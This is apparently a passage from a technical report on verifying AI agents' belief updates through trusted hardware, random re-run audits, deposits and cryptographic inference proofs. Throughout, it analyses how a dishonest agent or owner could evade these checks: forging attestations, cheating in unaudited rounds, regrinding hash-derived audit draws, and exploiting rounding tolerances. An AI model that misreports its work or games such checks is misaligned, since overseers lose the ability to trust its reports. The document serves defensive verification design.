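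Records outside the machine can also reveal a rollback that a local counter might not. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that someone who controls a server and has physical access to it can feed old encrypted data back into protected memory. The enclave could then return to an earlier state without restarting, so it might never check the counter. A peer that stores the latest fingerprint would still reject the next update.

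### Keys, firmware and the attested code

An attestation depends on more parties, starting with the manufacturer, than a zero-knowledge proof, which depends mainly on mathematics and a correct verifier. Anyone who has a certified signing key can write a valid report for a program that never ran. A government might force a manufacturer to hand over such keys, a possibility raised as speculation in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum by someone at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs.

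The parties also have to trust the software beneath the operator. With SGX, this can be a thin layer that supports one application, while TDX includes a complete operating system. Cloud providers add their own firmware. According to the same post, Google publishes its firmware as a signed file without the source code, so customers can confirm that they have Google's file but can't check what it does. On Azure, the chip measures a layer of Microsoft's software and not the customer's system directly. Microsoft has published that layer's source code, but outsiders can't confirm that the running copy matches it.

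The attested program may have bugs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful attestation as evidence that a machine was launched with the approved software. If an attacker later uses a bug to take over the program, the launch measurement does not change. A short operator with a small validator is much easier to inspect for such bugs than a model server with hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

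Confidential inputs may also reach the wrong server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into encrypted connections that include an attestation. An attacker could redirect such a connection so that the client verified a genuine server but encrypted its data for a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A hospital that releases patient records to an enclave this way would be exposed.

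### When the agent's operator owns the machine

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated attestation on the main platforms. They used cheap equipment to extract keys from Intel and AMD systems, and those keys put Nvidia's confidential GPU mode at risk too, according to SC Media. An attacker with such keys can produce reports that pass the standard checks even when the software is running outside a TEE.

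Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, which means its products were never designed to withstand them. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and said it planned no mitigations, and that nobody had found evidence of the attack in real use. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described new attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines, one of which lets a rogue host forge attestation reports.

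This exclusion may be acceptable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider. The provider guards its buildings and would lose business if customers learned that it had tampered with their machines. Belief updates are a harder case because the check is supposed to constrain the agent's owner. If the machine is in the owner's office, the owner has both physical access and a motive. One successful attack would let the owner sign any belief in any round, and the signature would still pass the router's check. A TEE in the owner's hands still stops owners who lack the skill or incentive for such an attack, which may be enough when little depends on the agent's beliefs. When a false update is worth more than the attack costs, the router should treat the attestation as no better than the owner's word.

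The obvious solution is to put the enclave in a data centre that the agent's owner doesn't control. The router then needs evidence of the enclave's location, which a standard attestation doesn't provide. According to the forum post, someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. Azure's reports include a certificate showing that the machine is in Azure. Nitro's reports, like the ones Jin and colleagues used, carry Amazon's signature, but Nitro has no hardware memory encryption, so users rely on Amazon for everything. Intel has specified a way for any hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools were not available at the time of the post.

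The parties could also run the same operator in enclaves at several hosting companies and compare the results. One honest host is enough to expose a false update, as long as the operator gives identical results everywhere. But if the inputs are confidential, each additional host is another place they could leak.

Ansari (2026) reaches a similar judgement in *Beyond Training* about a much wider set of controls on running AI systems. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms it covers. Those 15 are ready only if the deployer cooperates, however, and Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

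## Re-running a random sample of updates

If an auditor can run the operator, the agent's machine needs no special hardware. The agent computes every update, and the auditor re-runs a small random sample that the agent can't predict. At an audit rate of 5%, the re-runs add about 5% to the total computation, far less than a full cryptographic proof of every model run would. Sampling makes most sense for operators that include a language model, since the router can recompute every log-odds update. The auditor will miss any false update outside the sample, so the parties also need a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

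### Why the agent must commit first

An audit works as follows:

1. The agent computes an update and sends the router a signed commitment to the old belief state, the event, the new belief state and the round number.
2. The agent stores everything a later re-run needs. For a language model, this includes the weights, the instruction, the software versions and the random seed.
3. Once the router has the commitment, a random draw selects the update for audit with probability q.
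4. If the draw selects it, the agent hands over the stored inputs. The auditor checks them against the commitment, runs the operator and compares the result with the reported state.
5. If the results don't match, or if the agent misses the deadline for handing over its records, the agent pays the penalty.

If the agent knew the draw in advance, it could follow the contract in the selected rounds and cheat in all the others, and no audit would find a false update. The commitment also has to cover the inputs. Suppose the agent in the running example is at 59% when it receives the citation, and it reports 1% instead of 26%. Without a commitment to its old state, it could tell the auditor that it had been at 4%, and the same citation does lead from 4% to 1%. The deadline stops the agent from claiming to have lost the records whenever the draw selects a false update.

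Neither the agent nor the auditor should control which updates are audited. Each can commit to a random number and then reveal it, and the two numbers together determine the sample. A party that refuses to reveal its number has to forfeit, because otherwise it could back out of any draw it disliked. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) describes a similar method for choosing the auditor, in which the customer and the contractor jointly commit to a randomly drawn verifier. A customer who picks a friendly verifier instead will lack the contractor's signature in a dispute.

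### The chance of catching a false update

Each false update escapes the draw with probability 1 − q. If the draws are independent, all c false updates escape with probability (1 − q)ᶜ, so the auditor catches at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^c$$

| False updates | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |
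| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching an agent that makes about 3/q false updates, however many honest updates it also makes. If the auditor re-runs 5% of updates, it has this chance of catching an agent that makes about 60 false updates, whether there are 200 updates in total or two million. But the auditor re-runs about 10 updates in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

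The auditor could also draw a fixed quota, such as exactly 10 updates out of 200. This raises the chance of catching at least one of 60 false updates from 95.4% to 97.4%. However, the agent has to commit to all 200 updates before the draw, because if the auditor announced its choices round by round, the agent would know after the tenth selection that it could falsify the remaining updates without being caught.

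### How large the penalty must be

Let g be what a single false update is worth to the agent's owner, and S the penalty. With probability 1 − q the auditor misses the update and the owner gains g. With probability q the auditor catches it, the router cancels the update and the owner loses S. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$(1-q)\,g - q\,S < 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad S > \frac{g\,(1-q)}{q}$$

To deter a false update worth g to the agent's owner, the penalty must exceed 99g at an audit rate of 1%, 19g at 5%, and 4g at 20%. If the owner keeps the gain even when caught, for example because someone has already acted on the false belief, the penalty at 5% must exceed 20g. Repeated cheating doesn't require a larger penalty. For two false updates worth g each, where one failed audit cancels both gains, a penalty of about 18.5g is enough at 5%.

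Most work on audits of this kind concerns markets for computing power, where a cheat gains only the cost of the work it skips. *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (2020) therefore ties the security deposit to the estimated price of the job. But a belief update can be worth far more than it costs to compute. If a one-cent model run can tip a decision worth $10,000 to the agent's owner, a deposit of 19 times the cost of the run is only 19 cents, which is useless. The deposit should be 19 times the value of the decision, or $190,000.

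The formula also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false update. If it does so only half the time, the effective audit rate is 2.5% and the penalty has to exceed 39g. Large penalties also make false alarms expensive. If 1% of the re-runs of honest updates fail, an honest agent audited at a 5% rate over 200 updates has a 9.5% chance of failing at least one audit, and might lose a deposit of 19g. An auditor should therefore repeat a failed check, preferably on another machine, before anyone collects a penalty.

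### Disposable agents and dependent draws

Deterrence works only if the agent has something to lose. A company that sells a well-known agent may care about its reputation, but anyone can start a new software agent in seconds at almost no cost. Suppose an owner starts 100 agents without deposits, and each makes one false update. An auditor who re-runs a random 5% of updates catches about five. The owner abandons those five agents and keeps the gains from the other 95.

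If each agent requires a deposit of 19g, the owner only breaks even, gaining 95g from the agents that escape and losing 95g on the five that don't. The router must hold each deposit until the audits are over, or the owner could withdraw it straight after the false update. Deposits are expensive for honest owners too, since 100 agents would tie up 1,900g. The alternative is to register agents under a person or company that is liable for all of them, which works only if someone can collect from that owner.

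A penalty doesn't deter an attacker who hijacks an honest owner's agent with a malicious message, because the owner, not the attacker, loses the deposit. The loss gives the owner a reason to secure the agent better in future, but the false update still happens.

The draws must also be independent. If the auditor selects 5% of discussions and re-runs every update in them, it has to load each set of records only once, but an agent that makes all 60 of its false updates in one discussion then has a 95% chance of escaping detection, compared with 5% under independent draws.

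Auditors can also cheat. If nearly every audit passes, an auditor can save money by approving updates without re-running them. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* proposes paying a bounty to a verifier who exposes a cheating contractor, or to a contractor who exposes a cheating verifier, and fining whoever cheated. The router could also plant a few false updates and check whether the auditor reports them.

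### One decisive false update

The main objection to sampling is that an agent may need to cheat only once. It can follow the contract for weeks, then misreport the one belief that settles an important decision, and escape detection with 95% probability. The penalty may not deter it, because g is largest for that update.

A partial answer is to audit every update that matters and sample the rest. Alqithami's test on 200 claims from SciFact, a public data set of scientific claims, gives a rough idea of how much auditing this would take. A language model answered each claim, saw retrieved passages together with persuasive messages from peers, and then proposed a new answer. PBRC accepted the new answer only if a separate labelling model agreed with it and the answer cited the labelled source. Alqithami reports that PBRC accepted 51 updates, 36 of which changed the answer, and kept the original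 answer for the other 149 claims.

The next table applies different audit policies to these counts, with a 5% sample of whatever the auditor doesn't check in full.

| Audited in full | Full audits | Sampled from the rest | Total re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 (5%) |
| Changed answers | 36 | 8 | 44 (22%) |
| Accepted updates | 51 | 7 | 58 (29%) |
| Claims with a usable label | 108 | 5 | 113 (56%) |

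Auditing the changed answers takes more than four times as much work as plain sampling but less than a quarter of the work of re-running everything. It does not catch an agent that ignores evidence, since such an agent reports no change. To catch one, the auditor has to judge which updates matter from the event rather than from the agent's report. The labelling model gave a definite label for 108 claims, so an auditor who checked all of them would re-run more than half of all updates.

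The proportions will differ elsewhere. The SciFact test used answers rather than numerical beliefs, with only one decision per claim. In Alqithami's simulation with 25 agents and eight rounds, PBRC accepted 78% of updates, or about 156 out of 200, when each label had a 20% chance of being wrong and a trigger needed three tokens. Only about 17 of the 25 agents ended with a different answer than they started with. If none of them switched more than once, auditing the changes and 5% of the other updates would take about 27 re-runs. Auditing every accepted update and 5% of the rest would take about 158.

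An agent can also set up a later reversal of its answer by making a false update that doesn't change the answer at the time, such as reporting 51% instead of 86% before a contradicting token arrives. When an answer changes, the auditor should therefore re-run that agent's updates back to the last state it has checked. Re-running updates that are plain arithmetic takes almost no compute.

Passing an audit means only that the agent followed the rule. Of the 36 changed answers in SciFact, 20 went from wrong to right, 12 from right to wrong, and 4 from one wrong answer to another. An auditor would have passed all 36 if the software applied the contract correctly.

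### Undoing a false update

For an important decision, the router can wait for the audit before anyone acts, which delays the decision by one re-run. With a random sample, the result often comes later, and the router then has to repair the record. For example, the agent that reported 1% instead of 26% receives a supporting token in the next round, which raises its belief to 4%. When the audit finds the false report, the router restores 26% and reapplies the token, which gives 59%.

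This repair takes a few operations if the language model only labels evidence, because the labels stay valid and the router only has to repeat the arithmetic. If the model takes the agent's current belief as an input, every later update was computed from a false input and needs a new model run.

The effects on other agents are harder to repair. In PBRC, a peer's recorded belief responds to valid tokens, not to the cheating agent's belief, so the false 1% doesn't spread directly. But the agent may have used it to decide which sources to search, or signed a judgement that peers accepted as a token. In Alqithami's simulation, every agent had all five tokens by the eighth round in 399 of 400 trials, so an audit that runs after the discussion may finish too late to stop them from spreading. The router can revoke the affected tokens and recompute the beliefs that relied on them only if each token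 records which agent and update it came from. The router can't retrieve a citation that the agent never looked for, or reverse a payment.

### Why honest model runs differ

The auditor can demand an identical result if the update uses log-odds arithmetic, but if a language model computes it in floating point, rounding can make an honest re-run differ slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 distinct replies, although the most likely next token was always chosen. In models that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks, other users' text can also affect which sub-networks a token reaches.

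An auditor can either accept differences between the two runs up to a set tolerance, or force both runs to do their arithmetic in exactly the same order. Setting a tolerance adds no work to ordinary updates, but an agent could cheat undetected by keeping its changes within the tolerance.

### TOPLOC: fingerprints of internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares values from the model's last layer, which represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. Rounding disturbs the small values most, so the provider records only the 128 largest, once for the prompt and once for every 32 tokens of output. It encodes each set as a 258-byte polynomial. The auditor runs the model on the finished text and compares its own values with the recorded ones.

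Computers store such values in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits. TOPLOC rejects a run if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas' mean difference exceeds 10 units or their median difference exceeds 8. In the tests, honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Swapping the model produced at least 125 mismatches, and adding a short instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67.

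Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but this result is weaker than it sounds because they chose the thresholds after looking at the error statistics from the same tests. They also say that small changes to a prompt, light fine-tuning and 8-bit arithmetic are harder to detect. The method is fast. For a 13-billion-parameter model, recording takes 0.26 milliseconds per token and validation takes 81 milliseconds.

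TOPLOC has a more basic gap for belief updates. It confirms that the right model processed a text, but not that the model generated the words. An agent could write the label "supports" itself, run the agreed model on the passage with that label attached, and submit a genuine fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues raise this objection against all fingerprints of internal values. The auditor therefore also has to check that the model would have generated the reported label.

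### DiFR: how far the reported word is from the expected one

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, does check the choice of words. Models usually pick each token with some randomness, which the software can produce by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, they add the same random numbers. The auditor then measures how far the reported token t* falls short of the token t̂ that it would have picked itself:

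$$\delta = \big(\ell(\hat t) + T\,z(\hat t)\big) - \big(\ell(t^*) + T\,z(t^*)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, z is the random number, and T is the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness. The gap δ is zero when the tokens agree, which happens more than 98% of the time. The auditor caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues calibrated their detectors on a pool of honest runs from different GPUs and configurations.

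They measured detection by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, using a stricter version of AUC that counts only thresholds with under 1% false positives.

| Output tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Attention memory cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
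| 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline AUC for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, is calculated without the limit on false positives. With that limit, the AUC is 0.977. The auditor can't detect the changed temperature in the pooled setting, but can detect it with a few thousand tokens when using the same GPU type and software as the provider.

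An agent that gives a one-word label for each of 200 updates writes only 200 words. An auditor who re-runs 5% of the updates sees ten of those words, which by these numbers is far too few to detect a cut-down model. A variant, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values as TOPLOC does and can detect 4-bit weights from only about four tokens.

But an auditor of belief updates mainly wants to know whether the label is false, and a single gap can be enough to show that. If the contract requires the most likely label, T is zero and δ is the difference between the scores of the best label and the reported one. In the tests of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one honest token in 10,000 had a gap above 2, apart from a few that the sampling filters had removed. On the multiple-choice questions that Solberg used to test integer models, the median gap between the best and second-best answers was well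 above 2. A tolerance of 2 would therefore catch an agent that swapped the label on a typical question of that kind, but the agent could still report either label when their probabilities are within a factor of about seven.

The tolerance has to suit the model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on one type of GPU, one token in 1,000 from honest runs had a gap above 4. The figures come from ordinary chat, so the parties should measure gaps from honest runs on real labelling prompts before they penalise anyone for a gap.

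An honest agent can also fail an audit if it wraps the user's message in the wrong template. Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two matched their advertised settings. The other three diverged more, and at least two of those were using an older template. The contract should therefore specify the template along with the weights and the instruction.

Checking a long reply takes less computing than writing it, because the auditor can process all the tokens at once, typically three to five times as fast. When the reply is a one-word label, each re-run takes about as much computing as the original, because almost all the work is reading the passage.

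### Exact re-runs and hidden test tokens

Two systems from early 2026 try to avoid wide tolerances. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) makes re-runs identical to the last bit. Each request fixes the GPU type, driver version, software package, decoding rule and seed, and special code always adds numbers in the same order. The auditor only has to compare two byte strings, so a near tie gives the agent no freedom, but the auditor needs the same type of GPU as the agent.

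The provider publishes a signed receipt with fingerprints of the request and the output, and the result stays provisional during a challenge window. Anyone can ask a small random group to re-run the request in a light audit, which carries no penalty. A full challenge brings in a larger committee, and the provider loses its deposit if fewer than two-thirds of the members reproduce its output. One honest re-run reveals a false result, but punishing it requires honest participants to hold at least two-thirds of the deposits. Confidential requests stay encrypted except inside the committee members' trusted hardware, so their secrecy depends on that hardware.

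Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, replace the re-run with a hidden test. The user inserts three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt, already knowing the scores the right model gives them. The whole prompt is encrypted, so the provider can't tell which tokens are the test. Honest runs deviated from the known scores by at most 10.9, while the smallest change to the model, a single step of fine-tuning, moved them by 471. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20. They varied only how many requests the GPU processed together, so honest runs on other hardware may differ more.

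This would suit a PBRC deployment that sends confidential evidence to an outside model. It doesn't help when the agent runs the model itself and can read the prompt. Computing on encrypted text is also still slow, though Pal and colleagues report that one such method runs about 15 times as fast as a zero-knowledge proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. A provider could also skip part of the text. If it drops one random token from a 100-token prompt, it has a 97% chance of avoiding all three test tokens.

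### Verde: a referee for two conflicting runs

All these re-runs need an auditor who can run the model, but a small router may not have a GPU. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, let two providers do the work and give the router the role of referee. If both report the same result, the referee accepts it. If they disagree, it looks for the exact point where they parted:

1. Both providers send fingerprints of their intermediate states. The referee finds the first step that started from the same state and ended in different ones.
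2. For that step, both send a fingerprint for every operation in the model, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
3. Both reveal their records of that operation. If the records disagree about which operation it was, the referee consults the published structure of the model. If they disagree about an input, it traces the input back to a value that both have already accepted. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes the operation.

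The referee needs about a hundredth of the resources the full model would need. Verde was designed mainly for training, where fingerprinting the state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds. Providers therefore save only some states and rerun the training between two of them if a dispute arises. Belief states are so small that the router can keep a fingerprint of every one. In a chain of 1,000 updates, it would find the first disputed one by comparing two short lists of fingerprints.

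The referee reaches the right result as long as one of the two agents is honest. If both are dishonest and agree on the same false state, no dispute arises. The agents should therefore have different owners, and neither should be able to choose its partner.

Verde also requires honest runs to match exactly, even on different GPUs. Arun and colleagues wrote a library for this, RepOps, which computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but always adds up the terms of each entry in the same order. With RepOps, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes 98% longer on an A100, so two runs take about four times as much computation as one ordinary run. The real overhead is probably higher, because RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, while commercial services usually run models at 16 bits or fewer.

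Sampling can remove most of the duplication. *Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012) analyses a customer who asks a second server to repeat a computation only with a small probability α, and so pays 1 + α times the price of one computation. When the answers conflict, the customer may need an expensive audit, which Verde's referee would reduce to recomputing one operation. For 200 belief updates at a rate of 5%, the agents would perform 210 runs instead of 400. With RepOps, the total is a little over twice the ordinary computation. Nearly all of the increase comes from the first agent having to use the slower arithmetic for every update, sampled or not. The second agent also has to see the inputs, so sampling suits public citations much better than patient records.

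## Committing to a whole computation and proving random parts of it

Verde's referee can find a faulty operation only if a second agent has done the same run honestly, but some designs need just one run. The agent commits to all the intermediate values the model computes (the trace), then reveals or proves only the few parts that a random draw picks. These designs check a small part of every update, whereas random re-runs check a few updates completely.

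### Sealing a run before the draw

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, cut a language model into pieces and prove a random selection of them. A model with L layers gives 2L + 3 pieces, so GPT-2 has 27 and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, has 47. For a belief update, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The model's owner commits to the weights once, and the router stores the result.
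2. The agent runs the model and records the values at every boundary between two pieces.
3. It commits to all the boundaries and sends the commitments to the router, which seals the run. Neighbouring pieces share one commitment, so the agent can't feed a piece anything other than the sealed output of the piece before it.
4. The router draws some pieces at random.
5. The agent proves those pieces and always proves the two end pieces, which Lim and Yong call anchors. The first anchor ties the prompt to the first boundary, and the last ties the final boundary to the word that the model chose.
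6. The router works out which pieces it should have received, rejects the update if any are missing, and checks each proof against the sealed boundaries.

On a laptop, GPT-2 takes 6.7 seconds to run in this system. Sealing the run and proving five pieces (the anchors and three random ones) takes another 28.0 seconds. The proof is 916 kibibytes, and the router can verify it in 0.16 seconds. When Lim and Yong changed one output word after the proof was finished, the last anchor failed.

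The draw must come after the seal, and the agent must not control it. Many proof systems save a message by computing the random draw from a hash of the commitments. Here, that would let the agent alter a boundary, see which pieces the hash selects, and try again until the draw misses the false ones. In a test with two false pieces among GPT-2's 25 candidates and three random draws, evading detection took fewer than two attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. If the router supplies a random number after the seal, the agent gets one attempt, and the draw catches it 23% of the time. The router must also accept only one sealed run per update, or the agent could seal several and submit one whose false pieces the draw misses. Lim and Yong's software can take a random number from outside, but whoever deploys it must provide the service that records the seals and enforces this order.

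### Why cost doesn't fall in proportion to coverage

If b of the M candidate pieces are false and the router draws s of them, the chance of drawing at least one false piece is

$$1 - \binom{M-b}{s} \Big/ \binom{M}{s}$$

For a single false piece, this is s/M. TinyLlama has 45 candidates besides the anchors, so five draws have an 11.1% chance of including the false piece. Lim and Yong proved the same TinyLlama run at five levels of coverage. The last two columns show the formula's result for one false piece and for 23, about half of the candidates.

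| Random pieces | Time to seal and prove | Share of full time | Proof size | Verification | One false piece drawn | 23 false, at least one drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 s | 5% | 75.5 KiB | 0.9 s | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 159.1 s | 13% | 1.25 MiB | 1.5 s | 4.4% | 77% |
| 5 | 276.8 s | 22% | 1.77 MiB | 1.7 s | 11.1% | 98% |
| 10 | 324.7 s | 26% | 5.08 MiB | 3.7 s | 22.2% | over 99.9% |
| 45 | 1,256.1 s | 100% | 25.98 MiB | 17.7 s | 100% | 100% |

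With five random pieces, the agent does 22% of the work for 11.1% coverage, partly because it has to seal every boundary and prove both anchors however few pieces the router draws. That takes about a minute. The pieces also differ in size. Going from two random pieces to five added 118 seconds, while going from five to ten added only 48, presumably because the second draw included smaller pieces. Each row is a single measurement, so the exact shares would change with another draw. The times leave out the 88 seconds the agent needs to produce the trace at any level of coverage. With those included, five random pieces take 27% of the full time.

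Sampling is much better at catching an agent that gets many pieces wrong, for example by running a cheaper model throughout. If half the candidates are false, five draws catch the agent 98% of the time.

Larger models have more pieces, so the same number of draws covers a smaller share of them. Lim and Yong completed one run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, proving three pieces drawn at random from 161, which gave a 1.9% chance of catching a single false piece. Sealing and proving took 21 minutes, and verification took 46 seconds. If the agent repeated the same fault in every update, the router would need 37 updates for an even chance of catching it and 160 for a 95% chance. Producing the trace took 13.5 hours because the integer engine used only one processor thread.

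Several short inputs can share one proof. Doubling TinyLlama's maximum input from 8 to 16 word fragments raised the proving time by only 4%, because most of the work depends on the weights. Lim and Yong therefore packed twelve requests into one run and proved them together in 182 seconds, or 15 seconds each instead of 99. The five evidence tokens in Alqithami's experiment could share a run in this way. But all the packed requests depend on the same random draw, so packing twelve doesn't give the router twelve chances to catch the agent. A request's position in the pack also affects the rounding and can change the model's answer, so the contract would have to specify where each passage goes.

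Even the partial proofs are slow compared with the best full ones. Proving five random pieces took 277 seconds on a server's CPUs, for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and at most eight word fragments. Sable fully proves a model about 30 times as large, over 4,096 fragments, in a third of that time on one GPU. Sampling would save little unless it used a similarly fast prover.

### Revealing values instead of proving pieces

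Two other designs avoid proofs of the arithmetic. In both, the agent commits to its intermediate values and reveals a few of them, which the router recomputes from the weights.

In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the agent commits to the values that leave each layer. The router then picks some layers and positions, and the agent reveals the values there and the inputs that produced them. The router recomputes the values, allowing for small rounding differences. The scheme added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) to a 10.165-second run of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. On two newer models, it added 0.39% (Qwen3.5 9B) and 0.60% (Gemma 4 12B). Verification takes 12 milliseconds without a GPU.

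Much of the speed comes from how the scheme encodes the values. A commitment of this kind first fits a polynomial through the data, which is slow for one long list. Baser and colleagues instead arrange the values in a grid and use a polynomial in several variables. In a test on 4,096 values, using two variables instead of one cut the fitting time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds. The scheme needs a trusted setup, as Groth16 does.

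The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* follows random paths backwards through the network. The router starts at one output value, which is computed by taking a weighted sum of values in the previous layer and applying a fixed function. The agent reveals those earlier values and their weights, and the router repeats the calculation. The router then picks one of the earlier values at random and checks it the same way, continuing until it reaches the input. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the agent takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, and the router takes 12.44 milliseconds to verify a path. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, and roughly half of it is model weights, so this version doesn't suit an owner who wants to keep the weights secret.

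An ordinary language model has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each word fragment it can produce. A path that starts at a random output would almost never test the score of "supports" or "contradicts", so for belief updates the contract should require every path to start at the score of one of these labels.

### The assumptions that replace full soundness

Full soundness means that an agent has only a negligible chance of passing off a false result, whatever it does. The random-path protocol relies on a weaker property called trace separation. If two models give clearly different outputs for the same input, their intermediate values should also differ in many places, so a random path should reach a difference. The paper's tests support this. Differences were always measurable between two image classifiers on 176,100 paths, and between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 25 texts.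 Attempts to construct a false trace for Llama 2 also failed on all of about 3.5 million paths.

Trace separation applies to an agent that runs a different model and commits to that model's real values. If the agent can commit to any values it likes, one path has at most a 1/N chance of catching it, where N is the number of values in the widest layer. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, N is at least 4,096, so the chance is at most 0.024%. A 95% chance would take about 12,000 paths, and by then the router would have recomputed most of that layer. *Towards Verifiable AI* leaves full soundness for language models as an open problem. It argues that the protection extends to any kind of cheating if the model has only two possible outputs, because cheating can then only flip the answer. A contract shouldn't rely on this argument, even for a model that only chooses between "supports" and "contradicts",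 because the 1/N limit doesn't depend on the number of outputs.

Baser and colleagues give a formula for the chance that their check accepts a false run. Apart from a negligible term for breaking the commitment, it is at most

$$1 - p\,\big[1 - (1-\rho)^k\big]$$

Here p is the chance that the router picks a particular faulty layer, ρ is the share of that layer's values that are wrong by more than the rounding tolerance, and k is the number of values it checks there. If p is 50%, k is 100 and 1% of the layer's values are wrong, the router catches the agent at least 32% of the time. If only one value in 5,000 is wrong, the guaranteed minimum is 1%. The scheme therefore depends on a false result leaving many wrong values in a layer that the router is likely to pick. It caught 96% of the attacks in Baser and colleagues' tests, but that is an average over the attacks they chose, which included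 random noise in the weights and altered prompts.

The router can improve its odds of detecting cheating by favouring the layers that affect the output most. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that proves a model layer by layer, and ranks the layers by Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the weights. When only half the layers can be proved, choosing them by this ranking covered 9.6 percentage points more of the total sensitivity than choosing at random, averaged over three models. Wang presents this as a way to save effort and says that full soundness still requires a proof of every layer. The method assumes either that the agent doesn't know which layers the auditor will check or that the auditor accepts a limited chance of detection.

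PBRC's contracts are public, so a fixed ranking would be public too. Baser and colleagues tested agents that knew how the router chose its layers. With a fixed choice, every attack escaped detection, though only 4% both escaped and changed the output. With a completely random choice, 20% escaped and 11% did both. They recommend mixing the two methods so that every layer has some chance of being sampled.

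### Checking the run that the agent served

*Seal, Then Sample* proves an integer version of the model, which brings back the problem of honest agents near a tie. Lim and Yong's integer version of TinyLlama chooses a different next word from the original at about 15% of positions in Wikipedia text. FlashProve-Next, which Song describes, instead checks the floating-point run that produced the answer.

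While the model runs, FlashProve-Next records the inputs and outputs of the model's operations. For each sampled operation, the proof computes a reference result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within a rounding limit calculated for that operation. Each check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding differences don't build up from layer to layer. In tests on two small models, all 392,928 honestly computed blocks were within their limits. But PyTorch's default settings allow some partial sums at lower precision, and with those settings, 2,268 of the 3,024 rows tested in two kinds of matrix product in Qwen3-0.6B were outside their limits. A contract would need to specify this setting, or honest agents would fail these checks.

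FlashProve-Next samples from three pools: the computation that reads the prompt, the computation that generates the answer, and the choices of output words. By default it takes 105 samples from each, or 315 in total. If at least half of a pool is wrong, each sample has at most a one-in-two chance of missing the errors, so all 105 miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵ or less. Song allows for a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, and the chance that any of them succeeds is still only about 2⁻⁴¹.

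The guarantee begins at that threshold of one half. A run counts as acceptable even if just under half the computation in each pool, measured by the work it takes, is wrong and just under half the output words break the sampling rule. The proof can also catch smaller errors, because every sampled part has to pass, but less reliably. If 1% of a pool is wrong, 105 fair draws have a 65% chance of including an error, and if 0.1% is wrong, the chance is 10%.

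A stricter threshold needs more samples, and Song expects proving time to grow roughly in line with them:

| Threshold | Samples | Proving time compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

For Qwen3-0.6B, a proof with 315 samples took 65 minutes to generate on a consumer GPU. The proof was 150 megabytes and took 12 seconds to verify. At a threshold of 10%, the same proof would take about seven hours and could still pass with errors in almost 10% of the computation. By Song's formula, a threshold of 1% would need about 21,700 samples.

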